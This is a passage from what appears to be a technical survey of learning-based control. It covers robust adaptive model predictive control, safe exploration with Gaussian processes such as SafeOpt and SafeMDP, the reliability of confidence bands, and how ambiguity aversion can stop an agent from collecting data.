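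In the example, the simpler tube is larger than necessary. Starting from x = 0.5 with v = 0, the states that can occur after two steps lie between −0.05 and 0.5. The recursion gives [−0.25, 0.5] because it must keep the region symmetric around the midpoint prediction. A planner that can also choose the center, as in Lorenzen's design, gets the exact interval. With more than one state variable, choosing the center and scale still leaves the region's proportions fixed. Lu and colleagues let the planner move each face separately, which makes the tube less conservative than Lorenzen's. In a numerical comparison by Köhler and colleagues, a related design that Lu and Cannon presented in 2019 fell between Köhler's and Lorenzen's in both computation and conservatism.

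Zhang and Shi (2019), in *Adaptive Model Predictive Control for A Class of Constrained Linear Systems*, instead build their sets by intersecting least-squares ellipsoids. Unlike the least-squares regions discussed earlier, these contain the true model with certainty, but only because Zhang and Shi assume the system has no disturbance.

### Learning for performance, fixed margins for safety

All four designs use what they learn to relax the safety check. In *Provably Safe and Robust Learning-Based Model Predictive Control*, Aswani, Gonzalez and colleagues (2011) deliberately keep the check fixed. Their controller uses a learned model, which any statistical method may update, to predict how well a plan will perform. It uses a separate nominal model, fixed along with its error bound, to determine whether the plan is safe. If the learned model is badly wrong, the controller may choose a poor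 plan, but only one that passes the safety check.

Aswani and colleagues surround the nominal model's predictions with a tube wide enough for the model's worst error, tighten the limits accordingly and require the tube to end in a robust terminal set. Their first theorem proves that the next state satisfies its limits and that the next planning problem has a solution, provided the modeling error stays within the stated bound. This condition is comparable to the assumption in the other designs that the initial set contains the truth. Lu and colleagues object that, because it uses a nominal model, this approach "cannot guarantee robust constraint satisfaction", but the original paper does not support the objection.

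A better objection is that the margins can start out very large and never shrink. The fixed check treats uncertainty about a as a disturbance, with a bound that must hold for every allowed state. In the scalar example with a nominal value of 1.5, the error (a − 1.5)x can reach 1.2 when |x| = 3, and the disturbance raises the total to 1.25. The feedback alone could then need an input of 1.25 after one step, which exceeds the limit of 1, so no plan passes the check. If the designer restricts the state to ±1, the combined error falls to 0.45 and the steady tube to 0.9. A plan then exists, but it has only 0.1 of room on either side, and new data never increase that room. The parametric tube has a steady size of 0.5 from the start because its allowance for uncertainty about a is proportional to the state. Aswani and colleagues acknowledge that the required terminal set sometimes does not exist.

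In return, the fixed margins protect against faulty learning. Aswani and colleagues tested this by deliberately making the learning algorithm on a quadrotor unstable, and the controller still kept the quadrotor from crashing into the ground. When the learning worked properly, the quadrotor overshot less and settled faster than under ordinary linear predictive control, and it caught ping-pong balls thrown by a person. In a single room with home heating and cooling equipment, their controller used up to 30 percent less energy than the existing thermostat on warm days and up to 70 percent less on cooler days. A set-membership design has no comparable protection if its update removes the true model, because the safety check then relies on the wrong set.

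Sinha, Harrison and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive Robust Model Predictive Control via Uncertainty Cancellation*, use the learned model in a third way, to cancel part of the uncertainty. They consider systems with known linear dynamics and an unknown nonlinear term, such as the effect of wind on a drone. The controller subtracts its current estimate of the part of this term that the inputs can counteract, and plans robustly against whatever remains. Most robust adaptive schemes for such systems only bound the unknown term, without using the data to learn its shape. In simulations, cancellation made the controller less conservative and let it find safe plans from more starting states.

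### What simulations and flights have shown

Petrenz and colleagues tested a controller that repeats the same task and so can also learn from earlier attempts. The system was a mass of 1 on a spring, with stiffness known only to lie between 0.5 and 1.5 and damping between 0.1 and 0.3. The controller had to bring the mass from position 4 to the origin without passing −0.2. They compared the controller with Köhler's design over 20 repetitions, and both kept shrinking the uncertainty set from one repetition to the next.

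The new controller adds a terminal set and a terminal cost that improve with experience. It stores the tube regions from its earlier plans, and a new plan may end in any region that fits inside a weighted average of stored ones. From there, the controller can use the stored plans to continue safely. These plans remain valid for the smaller uncertainty set because the sets are nested. The controller can therefore plan fewer steps ahead.

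| Controller | Horizon | Average computing time, seconds | Cost of last repetition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Köhler's design | 25 | 11.9 | 159 |
| Learned terminal set | 18 | 8.0 | 139 |
| Learned terminal set | 12 | 3.6 | 140 |
| Learned terminal set | 8 | 1.8 | 149 |
| Learned terminal set | 6 | 1.3 | 161 |
| True parameters known | unlimited | – | 135 |

Köhler's design needed a horizon of at least 22 steps to find any plan. With 12 steps, the new controller closed about four fifths of the cost gap to a controller that knew the parameters, in less than a third of the computing time. Since both controllers narrowed the set, this improvement comes from the terminal conditions. Narrowing the uncertainty set helps less if every plan must still end in a needlessly small region. The evidence comes from only one simulated system, and Petrenz and colleagues held the disturbance constant at 0.1 to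 make the repetitions comparable.

In *Robust Adaptive Model Predictive Control of Quadrotors*, Didier, Parsi and colleagues (2021) ran a version of Köhler's design on a physical quadrotor, which they describe as the first practical use of the method with a state-space model. Their model covered small movements around hovering, with 12 states, 4 inputs (one per rotor) and a time step of 0.1 seconds. In one scenario the quadrotor carried a package of unknown mass in wind, and in the other all its rotors lost efficiency.

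The standard theory assumes that the controller knows which input holds the system at its target. A quadrotor hovers when its thrust equals its weight, so an unknown mass means an unknown hovering thrust. If the mass is uncertain by 100 grams either way, the thrust is uncertain by about 1 newton, enough to accelerate a one-kilogram quadrotor by 1 meter per second squared. Didier and colleagues showed that treating the thrust error as an additional disturbance keeps the robustness guarantee, but they found this too conservative with their large initial set. Instead, they recomputed the hovering thrust at each step from the midpoint of the current set. The quadrotor then tracked its target with little or no steady error, in simulation and in flight. The guarantee no longer applied, so the flights are evidence that the method works in practice but are not a test of the guarantee.

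Sensor noise was the other difficulty. Like Lu and colleagues, Didier and colleagues preserved containment by allowing for bounded sensor errors in the update. They also kept the contraction factor at its initial value during flight so that the controller would run fast enough. As a result, the tube did not tighten as much as the shrinking set would have allowed.

Their linear model is accurate only near hovering. *Robust adaptive NMPC using ellipsoidal tubes* (2026) extends the approach to nonlinear systems. The controller linearizes the dynamics around its predicted trajectory, bounds the resulting errors with ellipsoidal tubes, and uses set membership to narrow the set of possible parameters. It guarantees recursive feasibility.

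*Robust Adaptive Lyapunov-Based MPC for Nonlinear Systems* (2026) reports another quadcopter experiment. The task was to control the vehicle's orientation with rotation rates limited to 50 degrees per second, over a planning horizon of 10 steps of 0.02 seconds each. The adaptive controller had lower average errors on all three axes than a non-adaptive predictive controller and used less control effort. The non-adaptive controller had a large constant offset. A wrong nominal model would produce such an offset even with no safety margins, so the comparison is stronger evidence for adaptation in general than for shrinking the margins.

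### When the first set is itself a guess

All the guarantees so far assume an initial set that certainly contains the true model. Lei, Siriya and colleagues (2026), in *Learning-based Homothetic Tube MPC with Non-Asymptotic Guarantees*, ask which guarantees remain if the designer must also learn that set from data. Their method first collects data with random test inputs, computes a least-squares estimate and puts a box around it. The half-width of the box comes from an error bound that holds for a finite number of samples. The predictive controller takes over after a minimum number of samples, which the designer can compute. From then on, it intersects each new box with the previous set.

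Containment is now only probable, so the guarantees that depend on it are too. The designer chooses a failure probability δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, every set from the takeover onward contains the true model, every planning problem has a solution and the system never breaks a limit. The risk doesn't add up across these events or over time, because the error bound holds at all steps simultaneously with probability at least 1 − δ, and whenever it does, the rest follows with certainty by the usual proof. With δ = 0.05, we would expect at least 95 of 100 controllers to run safely forever, while the others would have no guarantee. If a planning problem has no solution, the algorithm continues with the last valid plan and then falls back on the fixed feedback.

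The designer must still know a bound on the disturbance and at least an upper limit on the size of the true parameter vector, because the error bound depends on that size. The safety guarantee does not cover the initial data collection, when the state only has to remain bounded. For unstable systems, Lei and colleagues suggest collecting several short runs and resetting the system between them. After it takes over, the controller keeps adding small random inputs so that the data remain informative, and it tightens its limits to make room for them. In a simulation of an unstable system with two states, the controller satisfied all its constraints.

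### Changing the feedback, and seeing only part of the state

Most of these designs need one feedback rule that stabilizes every model in the initial set. In the scalar system, a feedback Kx does this only if a + K lies strictly between −1 and 1 for every possible a. No such K exists if a can be anywhere between −3 and 3, although the system is easy to stabilize for any single known a. Even when a common rule exists, it may work poorly for the models that remain later, as in the case where the data narrowed a to between 1.7 and 1.9.

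*Adaptive Tube MPC* (2026) therefore recomputes the feedback, the terminal set and the shape of the tube as the estimate improves. The standard proof then no longer works, because the previous plan relied on the previous feedback and terminal set. The algorithm tries the new design first. If the new planning problem has no solution, the algorithm returns to the previous estimate, which makes the previous plan valid again, and keeps what it has learned about the uncertainty set.

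Dey and Bhasin (2026), in *Output Feedback MPC with Adaptive Tubes*, apply the same idea to systems where sensors measure only some of the states. The controller cannot start its tube from a known state, so it needs a set of possible current states as well as a set of possible models. The current state depends on the unknown parameters, the unknown initial state and the past disturbances, so Dey and Bhasin bound it by using the measurements to narrow the sets of possible parameters and initial states together. Each new set lies inside the previous one and still contains the true value. To respect the limits, the controller keeps two margins, one for the error in the estimated state and one for the error in predicting how that estimate will move.

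When the algorithm returns to an earlier estimate, that estimate may lie outside the newest set. If it does, Dey and Bhasin enlarge the set just enough to include it. The enlarged set still lies inside the previous one, so the proof of recursive feasibility still holds. Their method requires the initial uncertainty to be small enough that the limits leave some room after the controller subtracts the worst initial estimation error.

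The simulated system had two states and one measured output. After the first update, the estimated state lay outside the tube that the controller had predicted for it one step earlier. This was not a failure, because that tube assumed a fixed estimate, and a wider outer tube contained the true state throughout. The adaptive controller outperformed its non-adaptive version, but only once it had learned enough.

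## Expanding the region an agent may safely enter

So far the agent has known the form of its model and lacked only a few numbers, so one observation could reduce its uncertainty about every state. Often, though, the unknown part is a whole function of the state, such as the slope of unmapped terrain. A measurement then reduces uncertainty mainly about nearby states, so the agent can safely enter a new state only after data from neighboring states have shown that the new one is safe.

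### Confidence bands from a Gaussian process

Most methods of this kind describe the unknown function f with a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions. The designer chooses a kernel k(x, x′), which specifies how strongly the values of f at x and x′ are correlated, usually less the further apart they are. After some noisy measurements y, the process gives every point an estimate μ(x) and a standard deviation σ(x):

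μ(x) = k(x)ᵀ (K + λI)⁻¹ y

σ²(x) = k(x, x) − k(x)ᵀ (K + λI)⁻¹ k(x)

The vector k(x) holds the kernel values between x and the measured points, the matrix K holds those among the measured points, and λ is the noise variance. The confidence band at x runs from μ(x) − βσ(x) to μ(x) + βσ(x), and a larger β means more caution. The functions that stay inside the band form the uncertainty set.

Suppose the kernel is exp(−d²/2) for two points a distance d apart, β is 2, and the agent has made one exact measurement, f = 1.

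| Distance from the measurement | Estimate | Band |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.995 | 0.80 to 1.19 |
| 0.4 | 0.92 | 0.15 to 1.69 |
| 0.5 | 0.88 | −0.06 to 1.82 |
| 2 | 0.14 | −1.85 to 2.12 |

If a point is safe when f is at least 0, the agent can certify every point within 0.47 of the measured point, because the lower edge of the band is at least 0 there. If the agent had measured a value of 2 instead of 1, that distance would be 0.83. Further measurements inside the certified region narrow the band just outside it, so the agent can certify more points.

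### Growing a safe set from a seed

Sui, Gotovos and colleagues turned this idea into an algorithm called SafeOpt in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (2015). SafeOpt looks for the setting x with the highest score f(x), such as the best parameters for a controller, without ever trying a setting that scores below a threshold h. The designer supplies a seed, which is a small set of settings known to be safe, and a Lipschitz constant L, which limits how much the score can change per unit of distance between settings.

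In each round, SafeOpt computes the confidence band and intersects it with all the earlier bands, so the bands are nested and the safe set never shrinks. Let l(x) and u(x) be the lower and upper edges of the result. A new setting x′ becomes certified if some already certified x satisfies

l(x) − L d(x, x′) ≥ h,

where d is the distance between them. Even if the score at x is as low as the band allows and falls as steeply as L allows, x′ is then still safe.

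SafeOpt next narrows the certified settings to those that might have the highest score and those, called expanders, where a measurement as high as u(x) would certify a new setting. It measures the one with the widest band and starts the next round. Expanders matter because settings at the edge of the safe set often have low scores. Sui and colleagues also tested a simpler rule that always measures the certified setting with the highest u(x). On some synthetic functions, this rule never explored the low-scoring edge and got stuck at a local optimum.

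Another test of SafeOpt used data from 351 electrical stimulations of rats with spinal cord injuries, where the safety threshold was a minimum muscle response. An ordinary optimizer soon chose a stimulation that fell below the threshold, while SafeOpt safely explored a large share of the stimulations it could reach.

### A safe region that the agent never finds

With probability at least 1 − δ, SafeOpt tries only safe settings throughout the run and, after a finite number of measurements, recommends a setting within ε of the best one in the reachable set. This set contains every setting that the certification rule can reach from the seed, in any number of rounds, when scores are known only to within ε. SafeOpt is not guaranteed to come close to the best safe setting overall, which may lie outside this set.

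The difference can be large. Suppose an engineer tunes a controller setting in whole steps from 0 to 10, with h = 0, L = 1 and a seed at 0. Repeated measurements determine each score to within 0.1.

| Setting | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True score | 2.0 | 2.2 | 1.8 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 1.7 | 2.6 | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| Certified in round | seed | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | never | never | never | never | never | never |

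At setting 4 the lower edge is 0.5, which certifies settings up to 4.5, but there are none between 4 and 5. SafeOpt therefore recommends setting 1, which scores 2.2, and never tries setting 9, which scores 3.0, even though every setting in the table is safe. More measurements of settings 0 to 4 would not help, because even eliminating the error of 0.1 would certify settings only up to 4.6.

If the engineer allowed steps of 0.1, and the score changed linearly between the values in the table, the algorithm would cross the gap. If the true score at setting 5 were −0.2, no step size would be small enough, and the engineer would need a second seed on the far side, based on knowledge from another source.

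Sui and colleagues mention a more permissive rule that also certifies any setting whose band lies above the threshold. *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (2015) uses only the band, without a Lipschitz constant. This rule could in principle certify settings beyond a narrow unsafe gap, which an engineer can reach by changing a setting from 4 to 6 without trying 5. A robot moving through space can't cross such a gap safely because it has to pass through the states in between.

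### Getting there and getting back

*Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2016) adapted SafeOpt to agents that have to move from state to state. A Markov decision process consists of states, the actions available in each and a rule for how actions lead from one state to the next. The paper's algorithm, SafeMDP, assumes this rule is known and deterministic, and only the safety of each state or action is unknown.

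Besides having a safe score, a new state must be reachable in one step from the existing safe set and have a path back to that set through certified states. Without the requirement for a return path, a robot could enter a crater with a safe floor and never get out. With probability at least 1 − δ, SafeMDP takes no unsafe step and, after finitely many measurements, has certified every state that is safely reachable at accuracy ε.

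Turchetta and colleagues tested it in simulation, using real elevation data from a 120-by-70-meter area of Mars divided into one-meter squares. The simulated rover could climb slopes of up to 30 degrees, and they set the safety limit at 25 degrees. The area included a hill too steep to climb and a crater that the rover could enter but not leave. Each method ran for 525 iterations or until its first unsafe action.

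| Method | Outcome |
|---|---|
| SafeMDP | Explored over 80 percent of the safely reachable area with no unsafe action |
| Without the return condition | Soon got stuck with no safe path onward |
| Without the safety condition | Crossed the crater's edge and took an unsafe action |
| Random actions | Took an unsafe action after some exploration |
| Without expanders | Stayed safe but explored only a small part of the area |

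The results show that each condition is needed on this terrain. They are weaker evidence for the safety guarantee, because Turchetta and colleagues tuned the kernel to this problem and used a much narrower band than their theorem requires.

### When the dynamics are unknown too

An agent that does not know how its actions change the state cannot search a map for a way back. *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues, 2017) instead uses a region of attraction, a set of states from which the current policy always brings the system back to its target without leaving the set. The method finds this region using a Lyapunov function v(x), which is zero at the target and positive everywhere else. If every step reduces v at all states where v is at most c, those states form a region of attraction.

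A Gaussian process models the unknown part of the dynamics and gives a band of possible next states, so a state passes the check only if v decreases even for the worst next state in the band. Suppose v is the distance from the target. At distance 2, the model predicts a next distance of 1.5, give or take 0.3. The worst case is 1.8, which is less than 2, so the state passes. At distance 3, it predicts 2.4, give or take 0.9. The worst case is 3.3, so the state fails. If later data narrow the band to 2.4, give or take 0.4, the worst case becomes 2.8 and the state passes. The region can then grow to distance 3, provided every state closer to the target also passes.

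The agent collects data where its uncertainty is largest, but only with actions that keep the next state inside the certified region for every model in the band. The policy then brings the system back. Berkenkamp and colleagues also adjust the policy as they learn, because a better policy can have a larger region of attraction. They prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the certified region always lies inside the true region of attraction and collecting data never takes the system out of it. With the same probability, an idealized version of the algorithm eventually certifies as large a region as it would if it knew the dynamics inside the safe set to accuracy ε. They tested the method on a simulated inverted pendulum, starting from a model with too low a mass and no friction. After 50 data points the certified region was considerably larger, and the pendulum never fell.

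Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues (2018), in *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration*, let the agent leave its safe region as long as it has a plan to return. The safe region stays fixed and serves as the terminal set for a tube of ellipsoids, which the planner computes from the bands at each step. If the planner finds no new plan at the next step, the agent continues with the old one, so Koller and colleagues don't have to prove recursive feasibility.

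Koller and colleagues began their pendulum simulation with 25 measurements from inside the safe region. With a horizon of one step, the agent could go only one step outside that region, and it soon stopped learning much. A horizon of four steps gave the best exploration. With five steps, the last ellipsoid was often too large to fit into the safe region, so the agent had to stay closer to that region, especially early on. They suggest lengthening the horizon as the model improves.

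### Safety filters

The planner can also serve only to check another learner's inputs. *A predictive safety filter for learning-based control of constrained nonlinear dynamical systems* (Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2018) describes a filter placed between a reinforcement learning algorithm and the system. The learner proposes an input, and the filter searches for the closest input that leaves a safe backup trajectory. This trajectory must respect the limits, stay where the model is reliable and end in a known safe set. If the proposed input has such a trajectory, it passes unchanged. If the search fails, the filter follows the last backup plan it found. The learner needs no safety guarantees, and a human driver could take its place.

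The scalar system from the previous section, with a between 1.1 and 1.9 and the terminal set [−1, 1], shows how a filter becomes less restrictive. At x = 0.8, the learner proposes an input of 0.5. With a two-step backup plan, the filter allows at most −0.54, because if a = 1.9, any higher input could make it impossible to return to the terminal set in time. If the data narrow a to between 1.2 and 1.4, the filter allows up to 0.22. It then changes the learner's input much less, although the learner's algorithm stays the same.

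Some filters give up part of the guarantee so that they can always choose an input. *Safe Exploration for Nonlinear Processes Using Online Gaussian Process Learning* (2026) requires a Lyapunov function to decrease even under the least favorable dynamics in the band, but includes a penalized slack term that lets the filter violate this requirement. Whenever the slack is above zero, the chosen input has no certificate.

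### Whether the bands contain the truth

The guarantees for these methods need the band to contain the true function at every point and at every time, and this depends on β. The formula in Sui and colleagues' theorem, with the band written as above, is

β² = 2B + 300 γ log³(t/δ).

B is an upper limit on the squared kernel norm of f, which measures how rough the function is relative to the kernel, and γ measures how much t observations can reveal about f. After 10 observations, with δ = 0.05 and γ only 1, β is about 211. With a band of 211 standard deviations on either side, an agent could certify almost nothing as safe, so researchers use small constants instead. Turchetta, Berkenkamp, Koller and their colleagues all did so in the experiments described here, so their theorems do not cover those runs.

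In *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) measured how often this shortcut fails. They generated 100 random functions with a kernel norm of 10 and drew 10,000 noisy data sets from each. With β = 2, the true function left the band for an average of 27 percent of the data sets. The rate varied so much between functions that the band must have failed nearly always for some and almost never for others, and a user would not know in advance which kind they had. They then ran SafeOpt 10,000 times on one function, also with β = 2, and it tried at least one unsafe setting in 2,862 of those runs.

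Newer formulas are much less extreme. Fiedler and colleagues recommend setting β to the kernel norm plus a noise term computed from the data. They report that the resulting bands are often not much wider than those from the usual shortcuts, and that SafeOpt stayed safe in their tests with a valid band of this kind. For the random functions above, though, β would have to exceed 10. The designer must also know an upper limit on the norm. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, conclude that engineers cannot currently derive such a limit from what they usually know about a system, so they cannot ensure that SafeOpt is safe in practice. In March 2026, *Inverse Learning-Based Output Feedback Control of Nonlinear Systems with Verifiable Guarantees* still described finding a reliable limit that is not too conservative as an open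 problem.

One response is to estimate the norm from data. In *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025), Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues generate random functions that fit the measurements and use a high value among their norms as the limit. By their formula, 64 random functions are enough for 99 percent confidence that the limit holds with probability at least 90 percent. This guarantee assumes that the true function's norm behaves like another draw from the same distribution, which is hard to check for a physical system. They applied the method to a real inverted pendulum. *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence* (2026) estimates the norm from how fast the approximation error falls as samples accumulate, but assumes that measurements are noise-free and that sampling is already safe.

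Fiedler and colleagues instead remove the norm from the safety check. Their algorithm, LoSBO, assumes that noise never exceeds a known E, and certifies x′ as safe if a measurement y at x satisfies y − E − L d(x, x′) ≥ h. This is set-membership estimation applied to a function. The Gaussian process only helps choose where to measure, so a poor choice of β can slow the search but not make it unsafe. The algorithm still needs a valid Lipschitz constant L, but engineers can often derive one from physics or a detailed simulation.

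Other recent work makes the bands tighter or extends them to more kinds of noise. *Optimal uncertainty bounds for multivariate kernel regression under bounded noise* (Lahr, Scampicchio and colleagues, 2026) derives a tight band for functions with several outputs, and the band holds with certainty under the paper's assumptions. *On Uniform Error Bounds for Kernel Regression under Non-Gaussian Noise* (2026) compares several bands in a safe-control task with an allowed failure probability of 0.001. The formula that Fiedler and colleagues recommend had the lowest success rate. *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (2025) adapts SafeOpt's bands to general noise models.

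### Larger and less predictable systems

SafeOpt and the method of Berkenkamp and colleagues check safety at each point on a grid. With 100 values per dimension, a pendulum's two state variables give 10,000 points, but six variables give a trillion. Fiedler and colleagues propose a variant of LoSBO that searches continuously and works in moderately many dimensions. Tokmak and colleagues divide the space into smaller regions, each with its own grid. A function can also have a smaller norm within a region than overall, which allows a narrower band there. Planning methods need no grid over the states, and Wabersich and Zeilinger simulated their filter on a quadrotor with 12 state variables.

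Computing time is a separate problem, because for an exact Gaussian process it grows with the cube of the number of measurements. *Scalable Gaussian Process Regression via Deterministic Trigonometric Features* (2026) replaces the exact process with a faster approximation and extends the error bounds to cover the difference. Koller's planner keeps its safety guarantee when it uses this approximation, but the designer still has to supply a limit on the kernel norm.

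Researchers have also extended the exploration guarantees to harder environments. *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (2025) proves that an agent with unknown nonlinear dynamics can finish exploring, to within a chosen tolerance, in bounded time. The agent follows only policies that are safe for every model still in its uncertainty set, and takes measurements wherever its uncertainty exceeds a threshold. *Safe Stochastic Explorer* (2026) extends safe-set expansion to environments where the same action can have different outcomes, so the agent must be able to return safely despite that randomness.

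## When caution stops the data from coming in

SafeOpt and related methods choose measurements that can enlarge the safe region or reduce the largest uncertainties. An agent that only picks the action with the best worst-case outcome doesn't do this, so it may never collect the data that would shrink its uncertainty set.

Suppose an agent chooses between two options in every round. The safe option always gives a payoff of 0.5. The uncertain option has a true mean payoff of 0.8, but the agent knows only that the mean is between 0.2 and 0.9. If the agent judges each option by its worst case, it compares 0.5 with 0.2 and takes the safe option. It learns nothing about the uncertain option, so the set is still [0.2, 0.9] in the next round and the agent makes the same choice again. It earns 0.3 less per round, on average, than the uncertain option would give, and this continues forever, adding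 up to 300 over 1,000 rounds. Containment and nesting hold throughout, and the agent always receives exactly the payoff it expected, so it gets no sign that it is missing anything.

Planning further ahead doesn't help if the agent judges each plan by its worst-case total reward. If the uncertain option's mean is 0.2, each try yields on average 0.3 less than the 0.5 the agent could already get, and nothing it learns can raise later rewards above 0.5. Never trying the uncertain option therefore gives the best worst-case total over any number of rounds. An agent that minimizes its worst-case regret behaves differently, because never trying adds 0.4 of regret per round if the mean is 0.9. If a single try revealed the mean, trying once and then choosing the better option would cap the total regret at 0.3. An agent with a single prior, uniform between 0.2 and 0.9, would also try the uncertain option,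 since it expects a reward of 0.55.

### Experimenting under ambiguity

Economists call a situation risky when an agent knows the odds and ambiguous when it does not. They often study ambiguity in bandit problems, where an agent repeatedly picks one of several options, called arms, and sees only the payoff of the arm it picked. If the agent has a single prior, the best plan is to play the arm with the highest Gittins index. An arm's index is the sure payoff per round that the agent would value as much as playing that arm with the option to quit later.

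*The K-armed bandit problem with multiple priors* (Li, 2019) shows that a version of this rule still works for an agent with a set of priors. The agent's incentive to try an arm falls with that arm's ambiguity and rises with the ambiguity of the other arms. If the safe option in the example became uncertain too, with a mean between 0.1 and 0.95, the worst-case chooser would prefer the option whose mean is at least 0.2 and start to learn about it.

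More risk has the opposite effect from more ambiguity. In *Models of Information Acquisition under Ambiguity*, Li finds that it typically increases the incentive to experiment. Suppose one try reveals an arm's fixed reward, and the alternative gives 0.5. If the arm gives 0.4 or 0.6 with even odds, trying it yields the same average reward as the alternative, and the agent can expect 0.55 per round afterwards because it can return to the alternative after a bad result. If the arm gives 0.2 or 0.8, the agent can expect 0.65. But an agent that doesn't know the odds and plans for the worst case assumes the arm gives the lower reward, so a wider spread makes trying it look worse.

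Worst-case choice is the extreme form of ambiguity aversion, but milder forms can also block learning. *Learning and self-confirming long-run biases* (Battigalli, Francetich and colleagues, 2019) describes an urn in which a third of the balls are black and the rest are yellow or green in unknown proportions. In each round the agent bets on a color, wins 1 euro if it is right, and learns only whether it won. The agent considers three cases equally likely: two thirds of the balls are yellow, two thirds are green, or each color makes up a third. A bet on black wins a third of the time in every case, so the agent learns nothing from it. A bet on yellow also wins a third of the time on average, but the agent can learn from the result which cases are more likely.

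The agent averages −exp(−λR) over the three cases, where R is the expected payoff in each case, so a larger λ gives more weight to the bad cases. One plan is to bet on yellow once and stay with it only after a win. By the paper's formula, this beats always betting on black if the agent values a euro in the next round at more than about 35 cents now when λ = 1, or 87 cents when λ = 10. In the limit where the agent considers only the worst case, the plan does not beat always betting on black, however much the agent values future rounds.

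If two thirds of the balls are yellow, an agent that always bets on black wins half as often as it would by betting on yellow, yet everything it observes agrees with its beliefs. Battigalli and colleagues call this a certainty trap. They prove that when only one action is ambiguous, an ambiguity-averse agent stops experimenting no later than an ambiguity-neutral agent with the same prior, and is no more likely to settle on the best action.

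When an agent has several ambiguous actions, some caution can speed up learning. In one counterexample, the agent can bet boldly, bet carefully or not bet at all.

| Action | Expected payoff, good model | Expected payoff, bad model |
|---|---|---|
| Bold bet | 9 | 1 |
| Careful bet | 5 | 4 |
| No bet | 4.2 | 4.2 |

The careful bet reveals the true model after one round, while the bold bet gives only noisy evidence. Suppose the good model is true, but a short-sighted agent initially considers both equally likely. If it is neutral about ambiguity, it bets boldly, and with probability 0.1 it gets a bad result and never bets again. If it is mildly averse to ambiguity, it bets carefully, learns the truth and then bets boldly. Battigalli and colleagues think such cases are unlikely in applications, because the most informative action would have to differ from the most ambiguous one. Even here,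 a pure worst-case chooser compares 4.2 with 4 and never bets.

An agent that dislikes ambiguity may still do little to remove it, because in a bandit problem it can't buy a direct answer and has to take the ambiguous action to learn anything. Anderson (2012) finds that ambiguity-averse agents have lower Gittins indexes, so they seem to undervalue what experiments teach, yet they are willing to pay more for information. Not every cautious agent would pay more, though. The worst-case chooser in the opening example would pay nothing to learn the mean, because the worst answer, 0.2, would leave it with the 0.5 it already has. If it instead had to choose between two options, one paying 0.9 and the other 0.2, it would pay up to 0.7 to learn which was which. Li shows more generally that the value of information does not always rise with ambiguity aversion.

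The pattern also changes when gathering information is separate from acting. In *Prolonged Learning and Hasty Stopping*, Auster, Che and Mierendorff (2022) study an agent that decides how long to collect information before making an irreversible choice. Compared with a single-prior agent, one that plans for the worst case tends to collect too much information when its uncertainty is modest and may stop too early when its uncertainty is high. In *Optimal Learning under Robustness and Time-Consistency* (2017), where sampling has a cost per unit of time, the best choice can be not to learn at all. *Robust Experimentation in the Continuous Time Bandit Problem* (2021) shows that an agent needs a more favorable belief before trying an ambiguous arm if it is more averse to ambiguity or if it gains a separate, unambiguous source of information about the arm.

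So caution does not always reduce learning. It most clearly causes too little exploration when the agent can learn only by taking the action with the bad worst case. Controllers are often in this position because informative data usually require larger inputs or larger deviations from the target.

### When data arrive but the range stays wide

A set of probabilities can also fail to shrink even when data arrive. Suppose someone else tries the uncertain option ten times. Each try gives a reward of 1 or 0, and eight give 1. The agent starts with every possible prior over means between 0.2 and 0.9, and updates each one by Bayes' rule. A prior that puts all its probability on 0.2 does not change, and neither does one that puts it all on 0.9. The predicted chance of success therefore still ranges from 0.2 to 0.9, and more tries would not narrow it.

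Statisticians call such a set of priors "vacuous" and call its failure to learn "inertia." Removing the completely certain priors doesn't solve the problem. Eight successes in ten tries favor a mean of 0.8 over a mean of 0.2 by a factor of 4,096, but a prior that gave 0.8 a one-in-a-billion chance and 0.2 the rest still predicts about 0.2. However much data the agent collects, the set contains a prior so extreme that the data barely change its prediction. A confidence set avoids this because it drops the means that fit the data badly.

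Peter Walley's imprecise Dirichlet model, from 1996, limits how much weight the priors can have relative to the data. With two possible outcomes, each prior counts as much as s imaginary observations, and the priors differ only in what share of these are successes. After k successes in n tries, the predicted chance of success ranges from k/(n + s) to (k + s)/(n + s). If s = 2 and the agent ignores the limits of 0.2 and 0.9, the range is 0 to 1 before any data. It narrows to 0.67 to 0.83 after 8 successes in 10 tries, and to 0.78 to 0.80 after 80 in 100.

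A worst-case chooser that saw those ten results would switch to the uncertain option. Without them, it would start from a worst case of 0 and never try that option, so Walley's model solves the problem of inertia but doesn't get the agent to collect data. The model's range is also much narrower than a confidence set. After 80 successes in 100 tries, an ordinary 95 percent interval runs from 0.72 to 0.88, so the true chance can easily lie outside Walley's range.

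In *Bayesian learning with multiple priors and non-vanishing ambiguity*, the agent updates only the priors that pass a plausibility test against the data. A "stubbornness" parameter determines how many priors pass, and the more that pass, the more ambiguity remains in the limit.

In dilation, an observation widens an agent's range of probabilities. Suppose a valve is equally likely to be open or closed, and a sensor reports its position correctly with an unknown probability r between 0.1 and 0.9. If the sensor reports "open", Bayes' rule gives a probability of r that the valve is open, so the agent's probability goes from exactly 0.5 to anything between 0.1 and 0.9. If the sensor reports "closed", the probability is 1 − r, which has the same range. A bet that pays 1 if the valve is open has a worst-case value of 0.5 before the report and 0.1 after either report, so an agent that holds this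 bet and chooses by worst-case value would rather not look at the sensor.

The range widened because the prediction about the valve now depends on r. The agent's uncertainty set for r has not grown, so nesting still holds. The agent can narrow the range by testing the sensor on valves whose position it knows. If the tests show that r is between 0.8 and 0.9, a report of "open" raises the probability that the valve is open to at least 0.8.

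### Probing on purpose

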